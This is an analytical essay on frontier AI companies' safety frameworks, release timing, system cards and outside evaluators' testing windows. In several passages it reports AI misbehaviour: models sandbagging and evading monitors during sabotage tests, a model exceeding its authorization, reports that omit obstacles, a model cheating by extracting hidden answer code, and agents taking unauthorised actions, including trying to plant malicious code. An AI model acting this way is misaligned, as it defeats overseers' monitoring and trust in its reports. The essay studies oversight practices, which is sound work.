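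These clauses also weaken a safety team's position in an argument. An executive who wants to launch no longer has to show that the model is safe, and may only need to show that the team's objection applies equally to something already on the market.

### How the frameworks score, and how companies revise them

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores can't be due only to the standard being impossible for AI companies to meet.

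The governance results are the most relevant to who can stop a launch. The median company scored zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. In other dangerous industries, risk officers and internal auditors help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety decisions.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded companies' promises, which may differ from what the companies do. They also took their criteria largely from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-authored the study, so another group might have weighted the criteria differently. The study first appeared before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so the 34% does not apply to Anthropic's current policy.

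A score also goes out of date whenever a company revises its framework, and the company may not say exactly what it changed. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with the changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements that accompanied the revisions. Zhu then traced commitments through twelve revisions, producing 710 entries. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, the threshold, the strength of the obligation or the consequence of a bad result. Replacing "will" with "may" would count, unlike moving a paragraph. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

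Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies failed to mention 118 of them (30%), and for another 134 they mentioned the general subject but not the substance or direction of the change. On the strict count, which includes both groups, readers would have missed 252 changes, or 64%.

Most revisions made the frameworks weaker. Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. On the strict count, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, they failed to identify 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem vaguer about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them, but hardly more likely to leave a weakening out altogether.

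On the strict count, readers would have missed 78% of the changes to governance commitments, the worst result of any category. These commitments cover oversight, including who reviews a decision. Anthropic's largest rewrite, which produced version 3.0, made 86 material changes. Anthropic's account of them failed to identify 58 on the strict count and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening the pledge to pause, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

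Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped with the first round of coding and did the repeat checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient figure, originally 53%, changed more than the strict figure, which moved only from 67% to 64%. Zhu also warns that a change left out of a changelog was not necessarily concealed. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the individual promises that changed with them.

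### Two documents at the same company

Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording closely follows California's SB 53. Zhu reprints the framework's changelog, which lists four versions between 19 December 2025 and 24 July 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website where it publishes the framework, so outsiders could read the company's description of the changes but couldn't compare the texts. When Anthropic rewrote its main policy in February, it dropped a set of commitments on security audits. Zhu found a weaker counterpart to them in the compliance framework, but found nothing in Anthropic's explanation of the rewrite that connected the two.

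OpenAI has made a similar arrangement. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its own approach. The Preparedness Framework sets a higher bar for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

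In the legal document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risks unless it adds measures that reduce them sufficiently. The document doesn't name the person who decides what is acceptable. It makes one subsidiary responsible for compliance with the California law and another for compliance in the EU, and gives the Irish subsidiary's board oversight of the European side. For more detail on deployment decisions, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. That appendix describes a process involving the same advisers and executives, and states that the advisory group has no power to filibuster.

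SB 53 can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, and OpenAI identifies the legal document as its framework under that law. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce.

### What a written power proves

When a company puts a power to stop releases in writing, readers can tell what would count as a breach, but not whether anyone has used the power or would dare to. A company could publicly give its head of safety a veto and then appoint somebody who never refuses. OpenAI's leaders could follow every recommendation of a group they are free to ignore, perhaps because employees can ask what the group advised. Anthropic paused releases in the autumn of 2026, months after dropping its general pledge to pause.

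A vague promise of rigorous review is little evidence that a company's safety staff have a veto, because companies benefit from making those staff look powerful whether or not they have one. OpenAI had no such reason to write, in April 2025, that its advisory group can't hold up a decision. That statement is strong evidence that the group had no formal veto at the time, and stronger evidence than most of what other companies have written on the subject.

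Precise rules also let outsiders ask specific questions that would not matter if a company had promised only to proceed carefully. In the same 2025 document, OpenAI undertook to "halt further development" of a model with Critical abilities in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. It added that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first to reach it, two weeks after the company had said that the update was still in progress. OpenAI set out the safeguards it required in the same announcement, so it can argue that it met the condition. But outsiders can ask when it specified them and what work on Astra continued before then.

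A company can also change the rule before it applies. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and material updates go to the board committee "for oversight", with an explanation published within 30 days. Under a similar arrangement, a safety team could lose a written veto between two launches, and the public might learn of the change only after the second model was released.

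## Release dates and system cards as evidence

A safety framework sets out what a company has promised to do before a launch. To find out what the company did before a particular launch, most people have to start with the release date and the system card, which the company publishes anyway.

### Estimating the time between training and release

When a model is released months after training ends, outsiders may suspect that someone was worried about it. The length of the gap depends on whether it is measured from the end of pre-training or the end of post-training, which may come only days before launch. The same model can have a gap of six months from the end of pre-training and one week from the end of post-training, so anyone who quotes a gap should name the date it starts from.

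Companies seldom publish either date, but outsiders can estimate them from four clues. The table lists them from most to least reliable.

| Clue | What an outsider can infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date when outside testers received a first checkpoint | A working version existed by then, so the gap since pre-training is at least this long | The company may have gone on training the model |
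| Date the company gives for the end of training | The gap itself, often only to the nearest month | It rests on the company's word, and "training" may mean pre-training only |
| First internal use | A working version existed by then | It rests on the company's word, and "use" may mean five researchers or the whole staff |
| Knowledge cutoff, the latest date that the training data cover | Training ended after this date, so the gap is at most this long | The true gap may be many months shorter |

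The testers' date ranks first because two organisations know it and either could contradict the other. A stated training date answers the question more directly, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. Outsiders can check a knowledge cutoff by asking the model about events month by month, but it ranks last because companies may keep training long after they stop collecting data, and later training can add newer documents.

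These clues may reveal little, as GPT-5 shows. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released it on 7 August, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. Pre-training therefore ended at least 28 days before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same method gives at least 12 days, because Apollo Research received a checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Either company could have finished pre-training months earlier.

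The best public clue to the gap between GPT-6 Astra's internal evaluations and its release is a news report. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already run internal evaluations of the model by 7 August, at least 27 days before its release on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no training dates in its section on training, but it describes a hacking test built from software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The cutoff must therefore be at least two months before release, but it could be much earlier, so an outsider can't put a useful upper limit on the gap.

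### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-4, which it said finished training in August 2022. It released the model on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later, depending on the day in August that training ended.

During that time, in August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to "qualitatively probe, adversarially test, and generally provide feedback" on the model, according to the system card, as quoted by miclchen. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of eight release documents, reports that the card also covers OpenAI's own measurements and its changes to the model and the product around it. OpenAI admitted that its protections were limited and in some cases brittle. It said it had weighed the risks of deployment against the model's useful applications and what OpenAI could learn from releasing it.

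This is good evidence that OpenAI spent months on safety work, but much weaker evidence that safety concerns delayed the launch. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell whether the launch slipped. It started recruiting testers in the month that training finished, which suggests that it had already planned a testing period. Some of the work would also have made GPT-4 a better product, since customers, like safety staff, want a model that follows instructions. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT in November 2022, between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, which may have taken engineers and chips away from GPT-4.

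Proving a delay would require both a schedule from autumn 2022 with an earlier launch date and a record of why the date moved. That record would show that the safety team imposed the delay only if it also identified someone who wanted to keep the earlier date and lost the argument.

### Why gaps can be long or short

A company may take a long time to release a model because it is still training the model. An outsider could check this by finding out when the company last changed the model's weights. If that was a week before launch, nobody was holding back a finished model, although a safety team might still have asked for the extra training.

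A launch may also be delayed because the company lacks the chips to run the model for millions of customers. Checking this requires knowing how much computing power it had available for the launch, and when. If it had enough from January and launched in April, a shortage doesn't explain the wait. Product work is harder to rule out, because a company can always improve an app or negotiate with one more partner. The best evidence would be a dated note from the product team saying that everything on its side was ready, since product work wouldn't explain any wait after that date.

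Suppose, hypothetically, that safety concerns delayed 10 of 100 launches, and that five of those 10 came more than six months after pre-training. Suppose that 18 of the other 90 also had a gap that long, for ordinary reasons. Safety concerns would then have delayed only five of the 23 launches with a long gap. A long gap would raise the chance of a safety delay from 10% to about 22%, so a safety delay would still be less likely than not.

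The gap also leaves out some real pauses. Anthropic's decision to move a pre-training run from November to January would add nothing to it, because the gap starts only when pre-training ends. However, the gap would include a pause in reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause of this kind on its latest models intended for deployment, which would lengthen the gap for any model it affected.

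A pause in training can also make the gap between post-training and release misleading. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after resuming. If OpenAI finished training the model after the pause, the gap was shorter than 47 days, which could look hasty to someone who didn't know about the pause. The gap was longer if the model was finished before the pause, and could look cautious.

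Short gaps are just as ambiguous, because companies test while they train. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company counts how often its monitors flag bad behaviour during reinforcement learning and uses the counts when deciding whether to continue or modify the training. A model that has passed such checks for weeks may need little further testing at the end.

Outside testers began testing snapshots of GPT-4o in early March 2024, at various stages of training and with various safeguards, and OpenAI launched the model on 13 May. Measuring only from the last change to the model could show a gap of days and miss about ten weeks of testing. But the testing continued until late June, so OpenAI launched without the last six weeks of findings.

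The time between a risk announcement and a release can also understate how long a lab worked on the problem, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced on 1 September that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and released it two days later. But Axios had reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI had therefore been working on the problem for at least 27 days before the release, but without the original launch date, an outsider can't tell how much of that time was delay.

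To show that a short gap before release included a real check, a company could publish dated results from checkpoints during training, along with the rule it had set in advance for a bad result. One case of a bad result changing the plan would be stronger evidence than a long list of passes, because it would show that the model could fail.

### How soon the system card appears

The lag is the number of days from a model's general release to the publication of its system card. It was zero for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the day it published the card. It was also zero for GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the release that day. When a company releases a model in stages, an outsider should also count from the day the first partners got access,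 because a card published on the day of the public launch may still come weeks after that.

A system card published on launch day shows that the company tested the model and wrote up the results before releasing it. That takes some organisation, as the card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was 124 pages long. But executives may have set the launch date before the results came in, and the staff who wrote the card may have had no say in the date. The tests may also have covered a slightly different version from the one released. OpenAI warned in its card for o1 that it had tested a near-final version and that the released model might perform differently.

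Same-day cards are also too common to be strong evidence that a company's safety team has a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of companies whose safety teams have a veto publish the card on time, and that 85% of the others do too. An outsider who initially put the chance of a veto at 40% should raise it to about 43% after seeing a card on time, or lower it to about 18% after seeing a late one. So a late or missing card is stronger evidence against a veto than a card on time is for one.

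Companies also edit system cards after publishing them. OpenAI keeps a log of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card. Six days after the 3 September launch, it clarified which of its alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) it had built after training, said more about their limitations, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. These corrections are reasonable, but the people who approved the launch can't have relied on the corrected scores, so an outsider who wants to know what they saw needs a copy of the first edition.

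That log also affects how outsiders measure the lag for other models. OpenAI documented GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two other models in the family, in an appendix it added to the Astra card on 22 September. Someone searching for a card under either name might conclude that none existed, and someone using the date at the top of the Astra card would measure the lag from a date when the card did not yet mention them.

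In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi noted that on launch day OpenAI had reworded a passage about AI self-improvement. He paraphrased the change as going from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen", and thought it hardly mattered.

### What the Astra cards reveal about the release decision

OpenAI's cards for its two 2026 flagships differ in what readers can learn about the decision to launch.

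| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Release and card | Both on 3 September 2026 | Both on 17 November 2026 |
| Training and internal use | No dates in the sections on training and internal deployment | OpenAI checked the model's behaviour before widening its use by staff |
| Who decided, and on whose advice | OpenAI's leadership, with a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI writes that "we determined" the danger levels |
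| Changes after tests or incidents | OpenAI paused internal work that lacked the new safeguards | OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses, after it resisted jailbreaks less well |

The GPT-6 Astra card is unusually specific about who took part in the launch decision. According to the card, an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient" for the public launch. The Preparedness Framework assigns both groups these roles, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to mentioning the recommendation in public.

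The sentence doesn't make clear what the group recommended. The natural reading is that both the group and the leaders found the safeguards sufficient, but a stricter reading is that only the leaders did, after hearing unspecified advice. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the recommendation, its date and any conditions attached to it, without disclosing anything useful to an attacker.

OpenAI is clearer about delays inside the company. It introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could use Astra as a coding agent. It says it stopped work that didn't comply with the new safeguards until it did. But OpenAI doesn't date these measures, and it doesn't give the planned launch date or say how far the launch slipped in either that section or the card's safety overview.

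Readers can follow some of the reasoning behind the danger ratings. OpenAI used four biology tests to judge whether Astra was near its Critical threshold, which concerns helping an expert make a novel pathogen, and Astra fell short of the limit on all four. It scored 0.528 against a limit of 0.600 on predicting which variants of a virus shell would package successfully, almost the same as its predecessor's 0.529. It scored at most 0.40 against 0.60 on a protein test, and 0.45 against 0.75 on a test of how coronaviruses enter cells. On the fourth test, where a lower score is better, its best score was 12.58 against a limit of 9.40.

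Astra was therefore on the safe side of every limit, three of them by a wide margin. OpenAI concedes that the limits for three of the tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls all four limits preliminary. To judge whether Astra could have failed, a reader would still need to know whether OpenAI set the limits before it saw the scores.

The card also reports results that a company keen to look safe might have left out. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI launched it anyway, arguing that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to misbehave, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. That may be a sound judgement,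 but it means a worse result on monitoring was not enough to stop the launch.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users, Bloomberg reported. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it had found that the model's reports on its work omitted obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra's did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating why.

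The two decisions may be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been far worse than the new model, or its main fault could have been exceeding its authority. Without scores for both models on the same tests, an outsider can't tell whether the new model met a standard that Astra failed or OpenAI lowered the standard once it had a model it wanted to sell.

In the same card, OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, according to thezvi. He doubts that the model belongs at the Critical level for biology but says he isn't very confident. OpenAI deserves credit for including Sequitur's result, but it would be even more useful to know who at the company weighed it against the internal tests and why they were satisfied.

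### How Anthropic, Google and Meta have explained releases

Other companies connect test results to launches in different ways. Samadi's comparison covers documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, ending with Meta's first Muse Spark model. It examines whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a test to a decision, which is the right question here, but it is one scholar's close reading, with no scoring system that others could repeat. Companies have since replaced these models. thezvi reported that by late November 2026 users were comparing Google's Gemini Neon with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

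Anthropic's card for Claude 4 is the clearest example of testing that changed a launch without necessarily delaying it. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 posed enough chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk to need its stricter ASL-3 protections, but it couldn't rule this out, so it released the model with them. The card shows the finding, the rule and the consequence, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the protections were ready before the model was or, if they weren't, how long Anthropic held the model back.

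Google DeepMind explained Gemini 3 Pro in a short model card and a longer report under its Frontier Safety Framework. The card gives the conclusion that the model reached none of the framework's critical levels, and the report gives the reasons DeepMind considered the launch acceptable. Samadi doesn't think this is necessarily worse than one long document, so long as readers can easily move between the two. It does make the lag harder to measure, because an outsider has to record a date for each document. A short card published on launch day would be little help if the reasons came out a month later.

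Meta went further with Muse Spark and described the risk before and after its safeguards. Its tests suggested that, without safeguards, the model probably reached the company's high-risk level in chemistry and biology. Meta concluded that several layers of protection reduced the risk to an acceptable level for use in its own Meta AI product. Outsiders can therefore see that the model alone would have been a problem under Meta's rules. As Samadi points out, the case for release then depends on how well Meta tested the safeguards, including against people trying hard to defeat them.

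Meta presented the report as the evidence behind its launch decision. If the report had also given the dates of the first test in which the model reached high risk and the later test that cleared the safeguards, outsiders could have worked out how long the model had to wait for the safeguards. They would still have needed the planned launch date to know whether that wait delayed the launch.

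## How long outside evaluators had to test

Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before a launch comes only from the company. Testing dates are the main exception, because an outside evaluator can publish when it received a model and when it reported its findings.

The lab's and the evaluator's accounts sometimes agree. METR wrote that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. According to miclchen's list, OpenAI's system card says METR had it for seven days.

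OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. If it was counting calendar days, they differ by nearly a week. Outsiders can ask about this only because both organizations published a figure.

However, matching dates don't always come from separate sources. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that the UK AI Security Institute got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Anthropic's system card gives the same date, and the Future of Life Institute may have taken it from there.

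### When a test can change a launch

Test results can inform the decision to launch only if they arrive before executives decide, and early enough for the company to act on them. Suppose a company gives outsiders a model on 1 June, commits on 10 June to launching on 15 June, and receives the test results on 12 June. It can truthfully say that outsiders tested the model before release, but the results played no part in the decision. Executives could still reverse it, but they would have to cancel an announcement and disappoint customers, so it would take worse results to change their minds than it would have before 10 June.

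To fix a problem, a company may be able to adjust a filter in a few days, while retraining the model could take weeks. Anthropic had strong reason to hurry when it trained a new classifier during the suspension of Fable 5. The government lifted the suspension after 18 days.

A company can postpone a launch on the day it gets a bad result, so a short gap between results and launch doesn't rule out a veto. But with such a short gap, a company that got a serious finding would probably have had to choose between missing its launch date and launching with the problem.

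### Testing times from 2024 to April 2026

Most of the dates in the table come from miclchen's list. "Access to launch" runs from the day the tester received its first version of the model. "Results to launch" runs from the day the tester delivered preliminary findings or, if that date isn't public, from the last day of testing. Both are counted in calendar days.

| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Access to launch | Reported testing time | Results to launch |
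|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | About 7 days | 7 days | About 0 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not published | 15 days or three weeks | Not published |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks | 6 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | Less than a week | Not published |
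| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 days | Two weeks | 5 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 11 days | 8 days | About 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Not published | 3 working days | Not published |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Less than 12 days | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Not published | 8 days | At most 21 days |

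For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the launch date is the date on METR's report. The zero for GPT-4.5 is an inference that assumes METR's seven days began a week before release and so ended at about the launch. In the five cases where the gap can be calculated, the company had six days or fewer between the results and the launch. That is enough time to read a report and perhaps adjust a filter, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again.

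The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days of testing "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, an evaluation standard from the same year, describes that period as "often necessary" for substantially new systems. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 only five business days before launch and had only three days with Opus 4.6.

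GPT-5 comes closest to the recommended 20 business days, and whether it meets that figure depends on what one counts. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, exactly 20 business days after METR first had access. But METR's evaluation took three weeks, or 15 business days, so a critic can say that METR did only three quarters of the recommended work.

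The time METR had before sharing its preliminary results matters more for the launch decision than either total, because later findings would have been even less likely to change the decision. METR had 16 business days. If OpenAI had given it 20 and kept the same gap between those results and the launch, it would have released GPT-5 on 13 August, six days later than it did.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) nevertheless calls the evaluation a big step forward. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming on tests, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Three weeks of testing with this kind of access may be more useful than four weeks without it.

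The 20-day figure suits some models less than others. AEF-1's wording concerns substantially new systems, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max updated an existing line of coding models. Testers who already have a finished set of tests can also work quickly, but they need much more time when those tests don't suit the model. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks companies' safety practices, estimated that expert teams had spent about 10,000 hours developing the tests they run on new models.

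### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research had little time to test Claude Opus 4.6. It received its first checkpoint 12 days before launch, only eight of them business days, and Anthropic sent a second checkpoint on 26 January. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest. It told Anthropic that it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment of the model.

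Apollo later explained that such work is hard partly because models can recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need deeper access to deal with this, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings. If this was the difficulty in January, a few more days with ordinary access might not have helped much.

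Anthropic launched on 5 February without Apollo's assessment, so the assessment can't have been a condition of release. This is fairly strong evidence about Apollo's role but weak evidence about the company's own safety staff, who may have been satisfied with their own tests, three days of testing by the UK institute and a one-week window for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reported Apollo's decision in the system card, which a company concerned only with appearances would have left out.

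### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4's testers had six months, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

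The sources also criticised how OpenAI tested. It had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning models on purpose-built data. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a later version.

OpenAI disagreed. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI said that automated tests had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the released models. It also said that no standard required it to fine-tune models for testing.

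The story's eight sources are harder to dismiss than one would be, although readers can't tell how many of them worked on the same tests. Published dates partly support their account. METR had only a week with GPT-4.5 that February, but it had 15 days or three weeks with o3, the model OpenAI was about to release when the story appeared. At least one outside group therefore had more than "days" to test it.

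Part of the drop in testing time since GPT-4 may come from comparing the length of a whole testing programme with the time individual testers had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, which fits the six months in the report, but it hasn't said how long any one of them had the model. The "days" reported for newer models appear to describe individual testers. OpenAI could have settled much of this by listing when each group received o3 and when it reported back, but Heidecke's defence, as reported, included no dates.

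According to OpenAI's system card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results of its Preparedness evaluations and decided that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High threshold. The tests required by OpenAI's framework were therefore the main evidence for the people advising on the launch, and a shortage of time for the staff running them would have mattered more than the three weeks METR had for testing.

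### What the dates leave out

Companies usually do most of the testing themselves. OpenAI (2025) said it carried out extensive safety evaluations of GPT-4.5 before release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company ran most of that model's evaluations in-house. Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints during training. A safety team may have tested a model for three months even if outsiders had only three days, so a short outside window is poor evidence that nobody tested the model properly. But outsiders have to take the company's word for its internal work, which is the main reason they want independent testers.

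The published testing periods may not be typical either, because miclchen lists only models for which somebody disclosed one. Companies may be more willing to disclose long periods, in which case the usual period is shorter than the table suggests. But testers who feel rushed may be more likely to mention how long they had, as METR did when it wrote that its o3 work took "only three weeks", and then the usual period would be longer.

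Outside evaluators tested early checkpoints of GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, not the released versions. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of them sent Anthropic summaries of their findings on Sonnet 4.5 so that it could try to reproduce the results on both the early and final versions. This is a sensible precaution, although Anthropic does the checking itself.

METR received the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so its findings apply directly to the released model. But by the time a checkpoint is final, the company has finished training and may be close to launch. An early checkpoint leaves more time to fix what testers find, but the fixes or later training may change the model they tested. The best arrangement is probably to give testers an early checkpoint for several weeks and the final one for a few days.

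Outside testing has fluctuated since GPT-4 rather than simply declining. AI Lab Watch found that METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 and then seemed to have no special access for some time. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff. METR had only a week with GPT-4.5, but it appears to have had no time with several earlier models.

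### Outside testing since June 2026

For the most capable models released since June 2026, companies and evaluators have published fewer dates.

| Model | Release | Outside testing | Published timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR, on the final version | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | UK AI Security Institute, on early versions | None for the institute; two contractors spent about 100 and about 16 hours |
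| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | US organisations, reportedly; not the UK institute | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | UK AI Security Institute, before public release | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | METR | None, but METR dated its report 22 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September to partners, 13 October to everyone | UK AI Security Institute | Still testing on 12 October |

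The two contractors that tested Opus 5 were trying to get past its safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Hours of work measure testing effort better than dates do, since a tester can have access to a model for two weeks and use it for two days. But without a start date, readers can't tell whether Anthropic could have acted on the results.

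By July, some testers were complaining that they had days instead of weeks to test a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. For example, if a set of tests needs 5,000 runs and the company allows 1,000 a day, one group could finish in five days, but four groups sharing that allowance, each with tests of that size, would need 20.

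Testing also uses more computing power than it used to. The UK institute gave Claude Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, for each attempt at a simulated network attack. The institute warned that a higher limit would probably have improved the model's performance, so even a completed test may understate the danger. Test materials can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that information about a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

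More time doesn't always produce a clearer answer. METR tried to estimate the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and it considered neither figure reliable. METR (2026) relied partly on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals.

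Outside evaluators also depend on companies for permission to test and sometimes to publish. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies provide access and computing credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol if they relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

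Governments can affect access too. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK institute, reportedly the first such omission, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The institute could still find problems later, but not in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

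Anthropic may have had a safety reason, though it hasn't given one. Weeks earlier, the UK institute had reported that models in its hacking tests took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of them involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its controls. But a concern that outside testing had become too risky wouldn't explain why American organisations could still have the new model.

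On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to a Politico report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. The lack of a British evaluation is therefore weak evidence of either company's attitude to safety. American testers may have had longer, since the voluntary US scheme announced in June calls for companies to provide new models 30 days before general release. If companies kept to it, testers would have at least 20 business days, holidays aside.

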